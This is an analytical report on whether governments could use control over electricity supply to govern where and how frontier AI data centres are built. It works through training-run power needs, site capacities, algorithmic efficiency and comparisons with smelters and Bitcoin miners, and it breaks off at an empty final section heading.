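# Electricity access as a lever for governing where frontier AI gets built

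## What it means to govern AI through electricity

Governing AI through electricity means using public control over power supply to influence where companies build AI data centers, how quickly, and on what terms. The data centers at issue are buildings, or campuses of buildings, full of servers that train and run frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The largest data centers draw as much power as a city, and they generally cannot get it from the grid without the consent of a grid company, a regulator or a ministry. Those bodies decide mostly on grounds of reliability and cost. The question is whether a government could also use their decisions to manage the risks of AI, and how effective that would be.

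Governing AI through electricity is an offshoot of compute governance, which means influencing AI development by controlling, monitoring or allocating compute. Compute is the computing capacity used to train or run AI models, counted in arithmetic operations or in chips. Compute governance is attractive mostly because developers have to assemble the hardware before they train a model, but often learn what the model can do only afterwards. The usual design uses training compute as a rough proxy for danger. As Belfield (2024) describes it in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a government sets a threshold, typically 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and any developer planning to cross it must notify the government and submit to tests.

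Compute governance has focused on chips because few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips can also be counted, and a frontier training run needs enough of them in one place to be noticeable. Access to chips can therefore be a reward for compliance, since a developer that refused oversight could not lawfully gather enough for a large run. US export controls on advanced chips also rely on the scarcity of suppliers.

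Electricity enters this chip-based scheme mainly as an assumption that large amounts of power will be available in particular places. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less useful if developers could not concentrate enough power at one site, or if they learned to spread training across many. Governing through electricity would make this need for concentrated power a second point of control, alongside chips.

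### Power, energy and the terms of supply

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of energy use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). A 100 MW data center running at full capacity uses 2,400 MWh a day. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) compares such a site's electricity use to that of 100,000 households, which works out to an average of one kilowatt per household.

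Grids usually run short of capacity, measured in megawatts, before they run short of energy, measured in megawatt-hours. Lines, transformers and power stations have to meet peak demand, so a region can have ample energy over the year and still be unable to supply a new factory on a cold January evening. A large load, meaning a customer big enough to need its own grid study, therefore needs a grid connection, which is the physical link plus the legal right to draw a stated amount of power. US rules call this interconnection.

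Grid service comes in two main kinds, firm and interruptible. Under firm service, the grid company commits to maintaining supply. Under interruptible service, it may require the customer to use less power under agreed conditions, which is called curtailment. Customers who accept interruptible service can often connect sooner, because the grid company doesn't first have to build enough capacity to serve them when the grid is most strained. PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, announced a version of this arrangement in January 2026. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (Lu and Xu, 2026) reports that new large loads that do not bring their own generation may face curtailment before PJM turns to its pre-emergency measures.

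### How much power, and why it comes late

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, publishes the standard global figures for data center electricity use. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives consumption of 485 TWh in 2025. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 puts consumption at about 1,000 TWh a year by the end of the decade, double the current level, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the 1,000 TWh figure to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, so it is a projection under one set of assumptions about policy.

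Data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW, and would use 1,000 TWh in 2030, an average of about 114 GW. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centers took roughly 1.7 percent of it. They would take around 3 percent in 2030. Shares this small would not by themselves give anyone control over an industry.

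Electricity access is a lever over frontier AI because the demand for power is concentrated in large sites. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. That is more than 500 MW each on average, and each site needs its power in one place. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) summarizes the Outlook as finding that, in several major markets, demand from data centers already announced would exceed the peak demand of the whole local electricity system. Many of those projects will never exist, since developers announce more than they build, but even a fraction of them would be more than some local grids could absorb quickly.

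Electricity supply lags demand because grid infrastructure takes longer to build than data centers. According to O'Sullivan, a data center takes two to three years, while a high-voltage line or new substation takes about twice as long. Gas turbines and transformers are also in short supply, and the IEA reports that turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) includes turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines in a timeline of bottlenecks that extends to six years. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes a growing pipeline of projects that strains planning offices and delays approvals. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects, only some of them data centers, are stalled in connection queues worldwide.

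The forecasts have barely moved, which is one sign that these delays are limiting growth. In April 2025 the IEA expected 945 TWh in 2030. The largest technology companies then spent more than $400 billion in a year, with a further 75 percent increase expected for 2026, but the projection rose only to 950 TWh and then to about 1,000. The agency attributes this to bottlenecks that make faster growth less likely. Electricity is only one of them. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, will probably stay short through at least the end of 2027, and a company without it gains little from an early grid connection.

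### The argument for the lever

The case for governing AI through electricity starts with the fact that large data centers stay where they are built, while most of what goes into AI can move. People can copy a model, engineers change employers, capital crosses borders, and smugglers carry chips. Before a site of several hundred megawatts can operate, several parties must approve its land, substation, cooling and backup supply. Officials who know the power system therefore hear about a large data center well before it can train anything. They also work within institutions that already inspect sites, meter and ration power, and disconnect customers in emergencies.

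A government could attach conditions to a site's electricity supply, such as disclosing what the site will run or proving that its owner can shut it down. An authority with the relevant expertise would judge whether a model is dangerous, and the grid company would only wait for its approval, much as utilities in many places wait for an electrical inspector's approval before they supply power to a building.

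Advocates present power rules mainly as an extra layer of protection. Tests can miss a dangerous ability, companies can drop voluntary commitments, and stockpiles can defeat chip controls. Power rules would fail too, but perhaps for different reasons and at different times, so combining them with the other measures would leave fewer gaps. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the failures being different, and a company that moves its project abroad to escape domestic AI law also escapes domestic power rules.

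The advocates' main concession is that energy is less concentrated than chips. A handful of firms make the most advanced processors, but every country generates electricity, and a company can build its own power plant. Control over electricity is also weak against AI that is small, cheap, scattered across many sites, or already running in another country. It gives a smaller, local say to any government whose territory a company wants to build in, including many with no chip industry, while chip controls give a large say to the few governments with authority over the chip supply chain. To restrain AI worldwide through electricity, many governments would have to act together.

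A ministry that can demand customer lists and workload reports as a condition of a grid connection could also use them for surveillance or to favor a national champion.

### Steering, slowing, seeing and stopping

Proposals in this area tend to run together four aims that call for different tools.

Steering means influencing where companies build, from the country and region down to the point on the grid. It is the most common use of electricity access as a lever, since every refused connection sends a project somewhere else. Steering has little effect on the total amount of AI development, so a government that refuses a data center has still succeeded at steering if the company builds it across the border instead.

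The same government has failed if the goal was to slow AI, meaning to reduce the rate at which the industry as a whole adds compute or capability. Refusing a project achieves that only if the project is late or smaller wherever it ends up. Efficiency gains also weaken limits on electricity. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, so a fixed ration of megawatts would still permit a growing amount of AI work. Companies have used those savings to run more AI tasks and more demanding ones, and AI-focused data centers consumed 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before. A cap on power would therefore constrain companies, but less so each year.

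Seeing means that the government knows which large sites exist, who controls them and what they do. Power records are good for identifying large sites but reveal little about what they do. In the connection scheme that Lu and Xu model, the grid operator learns only how much power a site requests and the size of its connection; the type of work stays private. Even the size can mislead, because data centers often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first and fill it gradually. Learning more requires a legal duty to disclose and someone to check the answers. Governments can also learn a good deal without relying on grid records. The IEA tracks construction of AI factories by satellite and found that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months.

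Stopping means being able to halt a site that is already running, for instance because a model there is helping to carry out an attack. Interruptible service probably does not provide this ability, because the company chooses what to switch off. Lu and Xu simulated a gigawatt-scale data center under curtailment and found that 98.1 percent of the planned frontier training still went ahead, while smaller training jobs absorbed most of the swings in power. Their simulation penalized lost frontier training far more heavily than other lost work, but a real company would have the same motive to protect it. Fully stopping a site would require authority to cut its whole power supply, including on-site batteries and generators. That would also interrupt computing for any hospitals or banks using the same building, and it would not affect copies of the model stored elsewhere.

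### Four links

For any of these aims, the lever works only if a chain of four conditions holds.

Governing AI through electricity works only if frontier AI needs large grid connections. If developers could reach the same capability with a tenth of the electricity, or by using many sites too small to stand out in a grid study, controlling large connections would do little to govern AI.

To govern AI through electricity, the state must control the electricity supply. "The state" here includes ministries, regulators and regulated utilities, and their authority varies widely. Some can make a power allocation, which is a public decision about which users or industries receive a limited supply. Others must connect any customer who pays the cost, and can only choose the date.

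Conditional access means granting electricity only to users who accept stated obligations. Most obligations now in use concern the grid, such as paying for a new power line, accepting curtailment, or supplying generation. A data center could meet all of them without becoming a safer place to train AI, so a state that wants to make AI training safer must attach conditions that address safety.

Electricity access works as a lever only if the company cannot easily get power elsewhere. The company might move its activity to another jurisdiction to avoid the restriction (leakage), or produce power at its own premises, with or without a grid connection (on-site generation). Developers in the United States are already planning on-site gas plants, although the IEA judges that most data centers would rather connect to the grid.

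Because all four have to hold at once, moderate doubt about each adds up. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time. They are not independent, and the last two conflict because a company will spend more to avoid a more demanding condition. A company that would leave rather than accept an outside veto over its training runs would probably still agree to file a disclosure form. How much a government can ask depends on how long the company's alternatives take, so the years of waiting for power lines and turbines matter more here than the price of electricity.

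No government has a long record of using electricity to govern frontier AI, but several have long records with other industries that wanted a great deal of electricity in one place. Those records provide evidence about the later links of the chain. Electrochemical plants, which use current to drive chemical reactions, show what happens when a state attaches public obligations to the right to use power. Aluminum smelters are a test of how that bargain holds up over time. A smelter is expensive and immovable, so once it is built, bargaining power should shift from its owner to the host state, a pattern economists call the obsolescing bargain. A data center is also immovable, but its owner can move the chips out of it. Crypto mines, which run computers around the clock to earn digital currency, are the closest technical comparison, and their owners could pack up the machines and leave when a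 government cut off their power.

AI data centers differ most from smelters and crypto mines in how much the price of electricity matters. Electricity is among the largest running costs of a smelter or crypto mine, so low prices could persuade the owner to make concessions and high prices could drive the owner out. An AI company spends far more on chips than on the electricity to run them, and it mainly wants an early connection from the grid.

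## How much power frontier AI needs, and what power reveals about capability

Frontier AI companies build enormous data centers, but a single training run needs much less power than the size of those centers suggests. The largest one now operating could perform 10²⁶ operations, the usual regulatory threshold, in about two days.

### From operations to megawatts

The power a training run needs follows from a short calculation. Dividing the total number of operations by the useful operations a chip performs each second gives the number of chip-seconds. Multiplying that by the power each chip draws, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, gives the energy. Dividing the energy by the length of the run gives the average power:

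average power = (operations × power per chip) ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × duration)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 97 GWh on Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses as a unit of measurement. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the H800, a variant with the same peak, which this estimate rounds to 10¹⁵. At 40 percent utilization, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Each chip is rated at 700 watts, but the equipment around it brings the total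 to roughly 1.4 kW, which gives the 97 GWh. Over 90 days, the run averages 45 MW, with about 32,000 chips running the whole time.

The run uses the same total energy however long it takes, so spreading it over more time reduces the power it needs. It needs 135 MW to finish in 30 days and about 22 MW to finish in 180. A cap on a site's megawatts would therefore delay a run of this size without preventing it.

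Utilization is probably the least certain number in the calculation. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They assume 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. RL is less efficient because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips poorly. If all 10²⁶ operations ran at 10 percent utilization, the run would need four times as many chip-hours and up to 180 MW. The true figure would be somewhat lower because idle chips draw less power than busy ones, but Lu and Xu point out that operators keep idle chips switched on.

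Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, measures data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. It estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 MW of power for its computing equipment. Epoch AI says a whole facility typically needs about 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment, so the Abilene site needs about 1.05 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents for a site due in late 2028. With a planned 1,750 MW for computing equipment, that whole facility would need about 0.45 kW per H100-equivalent.

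| Run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days | Power per H100-equivalent | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 40% utilization | 1.4 kW | 97 GWh | 45 MW |
| H100, 10% utilization | 1.4 kW | up to 389 GWh | up to 180 MW |
| Chips at Abilene, 40% utilization | 1.05 kW | 73 GWh | 34 MW |
| Chips planned for New Mexico, 40% utilization | 0.45 kW | 31 GWh | 14 MW |

The last two rows assume that developers use newer chips as efficiently as they use H100s, which may be optimistic early in a chip's life.

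### The largest sites now operating

Epoch AI's latest estimates put five sites above 600 MW. The figures in the table count only IT power, the power for computing equipment.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 kW |
| New Carlisle (used by Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
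| Stargate Abilene (used by OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 0.88 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 kW |

Epoch AI estimates these figures from the outside, using permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. Where it knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies that number by the power each chip's server draws. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. In that ranking, from early November, New Carlisle was still first and Colossus 2 was at 946 MW.

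Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs far less power than a site like Colossus 2. Including cooling, Colossus 2 would need roughly 1.6 GW at full capacity. A 90-day run of that size on similar chips would need about 2 percent as much. If SpaceXAI devoted the whole site to training at 40 percent utilization, it could complete about 45 such runs in 90 days, or one run 45 times as large.

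Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest now planned, should reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, which implies that compute per megawatt at record sites is rising by around 40 percent a year.

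### Better algorithms need fewer megawatts

More of the improvement comes from developers finding ways to reach a given level of capability with fewer operations than from better chips. These savings in operations weaken the connection between power and capability the most.

In December 2026, Anthropic published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The same post disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance marks (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute has become an inadequate guide to what a model can do.

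*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the count includes RL. The post calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since capable models may soon be trained on clusters that nobody monitors. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. That seems right, so the disclosure does not establish how much compute the very best models need. It does establish that a developer with current chips could train models at or near the frontier using less than 34 MW for three months.

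Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the required compute is falling. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then modeled capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta trained several sizes with the same methods, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

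The estimates across the three Llama generations range widely, from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year, mostly because k is hard to measure from so few models. Llama 3.1 alone implies a factor of 20, a result that Ho and colleagues are suspicious of but have found no reason to exclude. Their central estimate was a factor of nine when they looked instead at the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable.

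If the power needed to train a model of a given capability fell by a factor of six each year, a threshold aimed at that capability would quickly stop working. A model that takes 45 MW for 90 days this year could be matched with 7.5 MW next year and about 1.3 MW the year after, on the same chips and schedule. With a factor of four, the central estimate from Llama 2, an equally capable model would need under 3 MW after two years. To keep catching models of that capability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold at the same rate, and it would soon be low enough to cover ordinary office server rooms.

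Small developers may benefit less than this, because many algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient improves a run of 10²⁰ by only 10 percent. Ho and colleagues assume the rate of progress is the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test it. If progress is slower at small scales, extrapolating down to one or two megawatts overstates how quickly small sites can catch up. The projected decline is more reliable in its first years, because a run that shrinks from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations is still large.

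Small developers can also copy a stronger model by training on its answers, a technique known as distillation, and so avoid paying to discover what works. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. Models whose weights anyone can download trailed the best closed models by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In its review of 2025, Epoch AI expected frontier capabilities to become widely available within a year, including on models that can run on a personal computer, which needs no grid study.

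Even a regulator who knew exactly how much pretraining a developer had done could still misjudge a model's capability. Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's post, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, with RL accounting for much of the difference. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and its GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Anthropic tested the models under differing configurations, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Still, the figures suggest that developers' own training records are an ambiguous guide to capability, and electricity use would be a worse one.

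### Why total demand still grows

Companies have not used these savings to build smaller data centers, mainly because the training run that produces a released model is a small part of their chip use.

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with all spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The final runs took 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data and models the companies never released. The figures for the Chinese companies come from their stock market filings and are more reliable than those for OpenAI, which come largely from press reports.

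Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute to serve users in 2024, on top of about $5 billion on R&D compute. That would put final training runs at roughly 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending, other R&D at two-thirds and serving users at about a quarter. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute that year, so spending should roughly track chip-hours, which roughly track electricity use. The share for serving users is probably higher now. The Epoch Brief found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

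Spending on R&D compute gives a rough estimate of the power used. Denain and Wu assume an hour on an H100-class chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. At $2.00 an hour and 1.4 kW per chip, OpenAI's $5 billion corresponds to about 400 MW running all year, Z.ai's $216 million to 17 MW, and MiniMax's $141 million to 11 MW. These estimates could easily be off by half, and Z.ai's excludes machines it owns. Still, two companies that publish competitive models could have run their whole research programs on grid connections of a size common among industrial customers.

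At the leading companies, growth in spending has easily exceeded the savings. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Individual training runs have not grown as quickly as spending, and OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI notes that data center construction continued while growth in training runs slowed, and it expects runs to start growing again with more capacity available. Developers also have more uses for each chip as models improve. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt the same kind of task many times, and a model that can work for hours on a customer's problem uses far more power than one that answers a question.

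A developer that received half the electricity it wanted would still have plenty for its most important training run, but would have to cut experiments or turn away customers. Algorithmic improvements come from experiments, so limiting a company's total power might slow its progress even though the limit could not block any particular model. How much it would slow is uncertain, because better ideas might make up for having half the chips, but researchers may need those chips to find out which ideas are better. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms but still describes compute as an important foundation for AI research, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

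### What a megawatt threshold can identify

A government can also run the calculation backwards, using a site's power supply to estimate the most computation it could perform. A site with a 50 MW connection and chips like those at Abilene can perform at most about 6 × 10²⁶ operations a year at 40 percent utilization, so its owner cannot secretly complete a run of 10²⁷ operations there in six months. With the chips planned for New Mexico, the limit would rise to about 1.4 × 10²⁷ a year, so whoever maintains the power threshold has to update it as chips improve.

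A site's compute can be far below the ceiling set by its power supply. New Carlisle has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips. The difference may be greater in China. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that Z.ai has built a gigawatt site entirely on Chinese chips and switched on part of it. The site's nominal capacity is weak evidence of how much training Z.ai can do, because part of that capacity is idle and the chips are less familiar. To estimate compute from megawatts, a regulator needs to know which chips are installed and how many.

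A large grid connection also doesn't identify a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Cloud customers, smaller developers and other users accounted for the rest. One building can also hold several of these users at once, with training in one hall and a chatbot in the next. A more detailed record of the site's power use may not distinguish them. Training makes thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, but *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that batteries, power converters and cooling equipment reshape this pattern before it reaches the grid. An owner who wanted to disguise a training run could presumably smooth the load further.

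Power thresholds miss some lower-compute models that regulators already care about. On Abilene's chips, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs 34 MW, less than the 50 MW at which New York's special rules for data centers apply. McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves out some capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 3.4 MW, so a site that did nothing else would fall below even Québec's 5 MW threshold. Splitting a run across several sites would lower the power needed at each one.

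A government therefore has to choose which sites it wants the threshold to cover. A threshold of several hundred megawatts would cover a few dozen sites at most, few enough to inspect individually, including those where the leading companies do much of their research and serve their users. A threshold of a few megawatts would also cover a large number of banks, hospitals and web hosts, and would still miss a developer with good algorithms who was willing to train slowly.

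## What smelters, miners and AI companies can pay for electricity

Charging more for electricity would barely affect an AI company, so it would be a weak way for a government to reduce the number of large data centers or move them elsewhere. An AI company could pay ten times the usual industrial price and still make money at current chip rental prices. Smelters and Bitcoin miners are more sensitive to the price of electricity. High prices helped close most American aluminum smelters and are now making older Bitcoin machines unprofitable.

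### Why some industries move to cheap power

Companies relocate for cheap power when electricity is a large share of their costs and their product is cheap to ship. Making a ton of aluminum takes about 14 MWh of electricity, so a site where power costs $30 less per MWh saves $420 a ton. A company will consider moving there if the extra freight costs less than that. Cement takes only around 0.1 MWh a ton, so the same move would save a cement maker about $3 a ton, and a short truck journey would cancel that saving.

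Bitcoin costs nothing to ship, and trained AI models and most of their answers cost very little to send because they travel over fiber-optic cable. The US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) expects companies to build training sites wherever enough power is available and to keep the sites that serve users closer to customers. An AI company can therefore choose a training site about as freely as a Bitcoin miner can choose a location, but it gains much less from cheaper power.

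The break-even power price shows how much less. It is the highest price a user can pay without losing money:

break-even power price = (revenue − all costs other than power) ÷ MWh used

A company can accept a higher electricity price at an existing plant than at one it has yet to build. To justify building, it needs revenue to cover both construction and running costs. Once the plant is built, the construction money is spent, so the company will keep operating as long as revenue covers the running costs.

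### Aluminum smelters

A smelter makes aluminum by dissolving alumina, a powder refined from ore, in molten salt and passing an electric current through it. Smelting a ton of aluminum takes 14 MWh, so each extra $10 per MWh adds about $140 to the cost. Aluminum traded at $2,838.50 a ton in London on December 1, according to 每日经济新闻's *伦敦基本金属多数上涨，LME期锡涨1.84%* (2026), so a smelter gets about $203 in revenue for every MWh it uses.

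If alumina, carbon electrodes, labor and maintenance together cost $1,500 a ton, an existing smelter would break even at an electricity price of $96 per MWh. The $1,500 is only illustrative, since alumina prices swing widely, and every $100 of error shifts the break-even price by about $7 per MWh. A new smelter also has to recover its construction cost. Gallucci's *US aluminum producers need cheap, clean power* describes two proposed American smelters, each with a capacity of about 600,000 tons a year. Emirates Global Aluminium expects to spend $4 billion on one, and Century Aluminum expects to spend $5 billion on the other. If investors want 10 percent of that back each year, the break-even price drops to $48 per MWh for the cheaper plant and $36 for the more expensive one.

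The industry's figures are close to this. The Aluminum Association, a US trade group, told Gallucci that a new smelter needs a 20-year contract at or below $40 per MWh. S&P Global (2026) reported that Molly Beerman, chief financial officer of the producer Alcoa, gave a range of $30 to $40 at a conference in December 2025. US wind and solar developers were asking $50 to $60 when Gallucci's article appeared, which was already too much for a new smelter.

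Trade policy can change these numbers more than electricity policy can. In January 2026, American buyers were paying a premium of 96.8 cents a pound over the London price, mostly because of a 50 percent tariff on imports. That is about $2,130 a ton, or $152 for each MWh a smelter uses. A new American smelter could pay far more than $40 for power if its owner trusted the premium to last. Beerman's figure, given when the tariff was already in force, suggests that Alcoa doesn't trust it to. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reached a similar conclusion when it modeled what the two proposed plants could pay. *Can America smelt again?* (Estibill Zalaquett, Gelsomino and Patel) reports that attractive returns require either power priced well below current industrial rates or premiums far above historical norms.

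The United States had 33 aluminum smelters in 1980 and has four now. The Aluminum Association mainly blames the restructuring of electricity markets, though Gallucci notes that a glut of Chinese metal after 2001 sped up the decline.

### Bitcoin miners

Bitcoin miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses, called hashes, and the network pays out new coins roughly in proportion to each miner's share of the guessing. The industry quotes revenue as hashprice, the dollars a miner earns per day for each petahash per second (10¹⁵ guesses a second) of computing power. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula:

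hashprice = (new coins per block + fees) × blocks per day ÷ total network guessing rate × Bitcoin price

A miner's break-even power price follows from hashprice and the energy the machine uses per trillion guesses, measured in joules per terahash:

break-even price per MWh = hashprice ÷ (0.024 × joules per terahash)

Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, compares two Bitmain mining machines: the newer S21 XP, which uses 13.5 joules per terahash, and the older S19K Pro, which uses 23. Hashprice averaged $48.47 in October 2025, according to Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*, and Hashrate Index put it at $31.27 for March 2026. It then fell to a record low of $19.04 on December 6.

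| Date | Hashprice | Break-even, S21 XP | Break-even, S19K Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (average) | $48.47 | $150 per MWh | $88 per MWh |
| March 2026 (average) | $31.27 | $97 per MWh | $57 per MWh |
| November 30, 2026 | $25.70 | $79 per MWh | $47 per MWh |
| December 6, 2026 | $19.04 | $59 per MWh | $34 per MWh |

These are upper limits because they leave out repairs, extra cooling, pool fees and the price of the machines. At $50 per MWh, an S21 XP now earns 77 cents a day after its power bill, and an S19K Pro loses about a dollar a day. If the power price doubled to $100, the newer S21 XP would lose $3.60 a day, and its owner would switch it off or move it.

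Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment also weakens any one government's tariff, because driving miners out of one country makes mining slightly more profitable everywhere else. The network regularly adjusts the difficulty of the guessing to keep the number of blocks per day steady, so when some miners shut down, the rest earn more per guess. Belov cites an estimate that the next adjustment will cut difficulty by 6.59 percent, which would raise hashprice by about 7 percent if the Bitcoin price held.

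### AI data centers

Electricity is about 7 percent of the annual cost of a large AI data center. Epoch AI modeled a typical American site with 1 GW of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia's GB200 servers, and put the full cost of owning and running it at $8.5 million per megawatt each year, or $8.5 billion. The model assumes that power costs 8.34 cents per kWh ($83.40 per MWh), that the equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent:

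1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 million MWh

7.1 million MWh × $83.40 ≈ $590 million

Doubling the power price would add $590 million, raising the site's total cost by 7 percent. To raise the total cost by half, the power price would have to increase by $600 per MWh, to about eight times its current level.

Electricity's 7 percent share of annual costs depends mostly on how long the chips last. Epoch AI's annual total is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, so electricity's share ranges from 4.5 to 8.4 percent. Figures from Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, suggest a larger share for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an annual power bill of $1.3 billion and hardware depreciation six times as large. Electricity would be 14 percent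 of those two costs combined, and less once financing and buildings are included. By comparison, a new smelter paying $40 per MWh spends about 20 percent of its revenue on power, and a miner running an S21 XP at $50 per MWh spends 85 percent.

An AI site's revenue is harder to estimate because companies that train their own models don't sell the chip time, but rental prices give a rough value. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, the chip generation in Epoch AI's model, at $9.52 an hour in late November. IFP gives the chip's peak draw as 1 kW. If we double that to cover the surrounding equipment, as for the H100, a B200 earns about $4,760 per MWh. The owner of Epoch AI's model site pays about $1,115 per MWh for everything except power, so the site breaks even at a power price of around $3,600 per MWh. Large customers with long contracts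 probably pay well below the quoted rent, but even at half that rent the site breaks even at about $1,270.

| User | Revenue per MWh | Break-even power price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| New aluminum smelter | $203 | $36 to $48 |
| Existing aluminum smelter | $203 | about $96 |
| Bitcoin miner, S21 XP | $59 | below $59 |
| Bitcoin miner, S19K Pro | $34 | below $34 |
| AI site, B200 chips at the quoted rent | $4,760 | about $3,600 |
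| AI site, B200 chips at half the quoted rent | $2,380 | about $1,270 |

The AI figures could be wrong by a factor of two and still be several times higher than the others.

### What a year's delay costs

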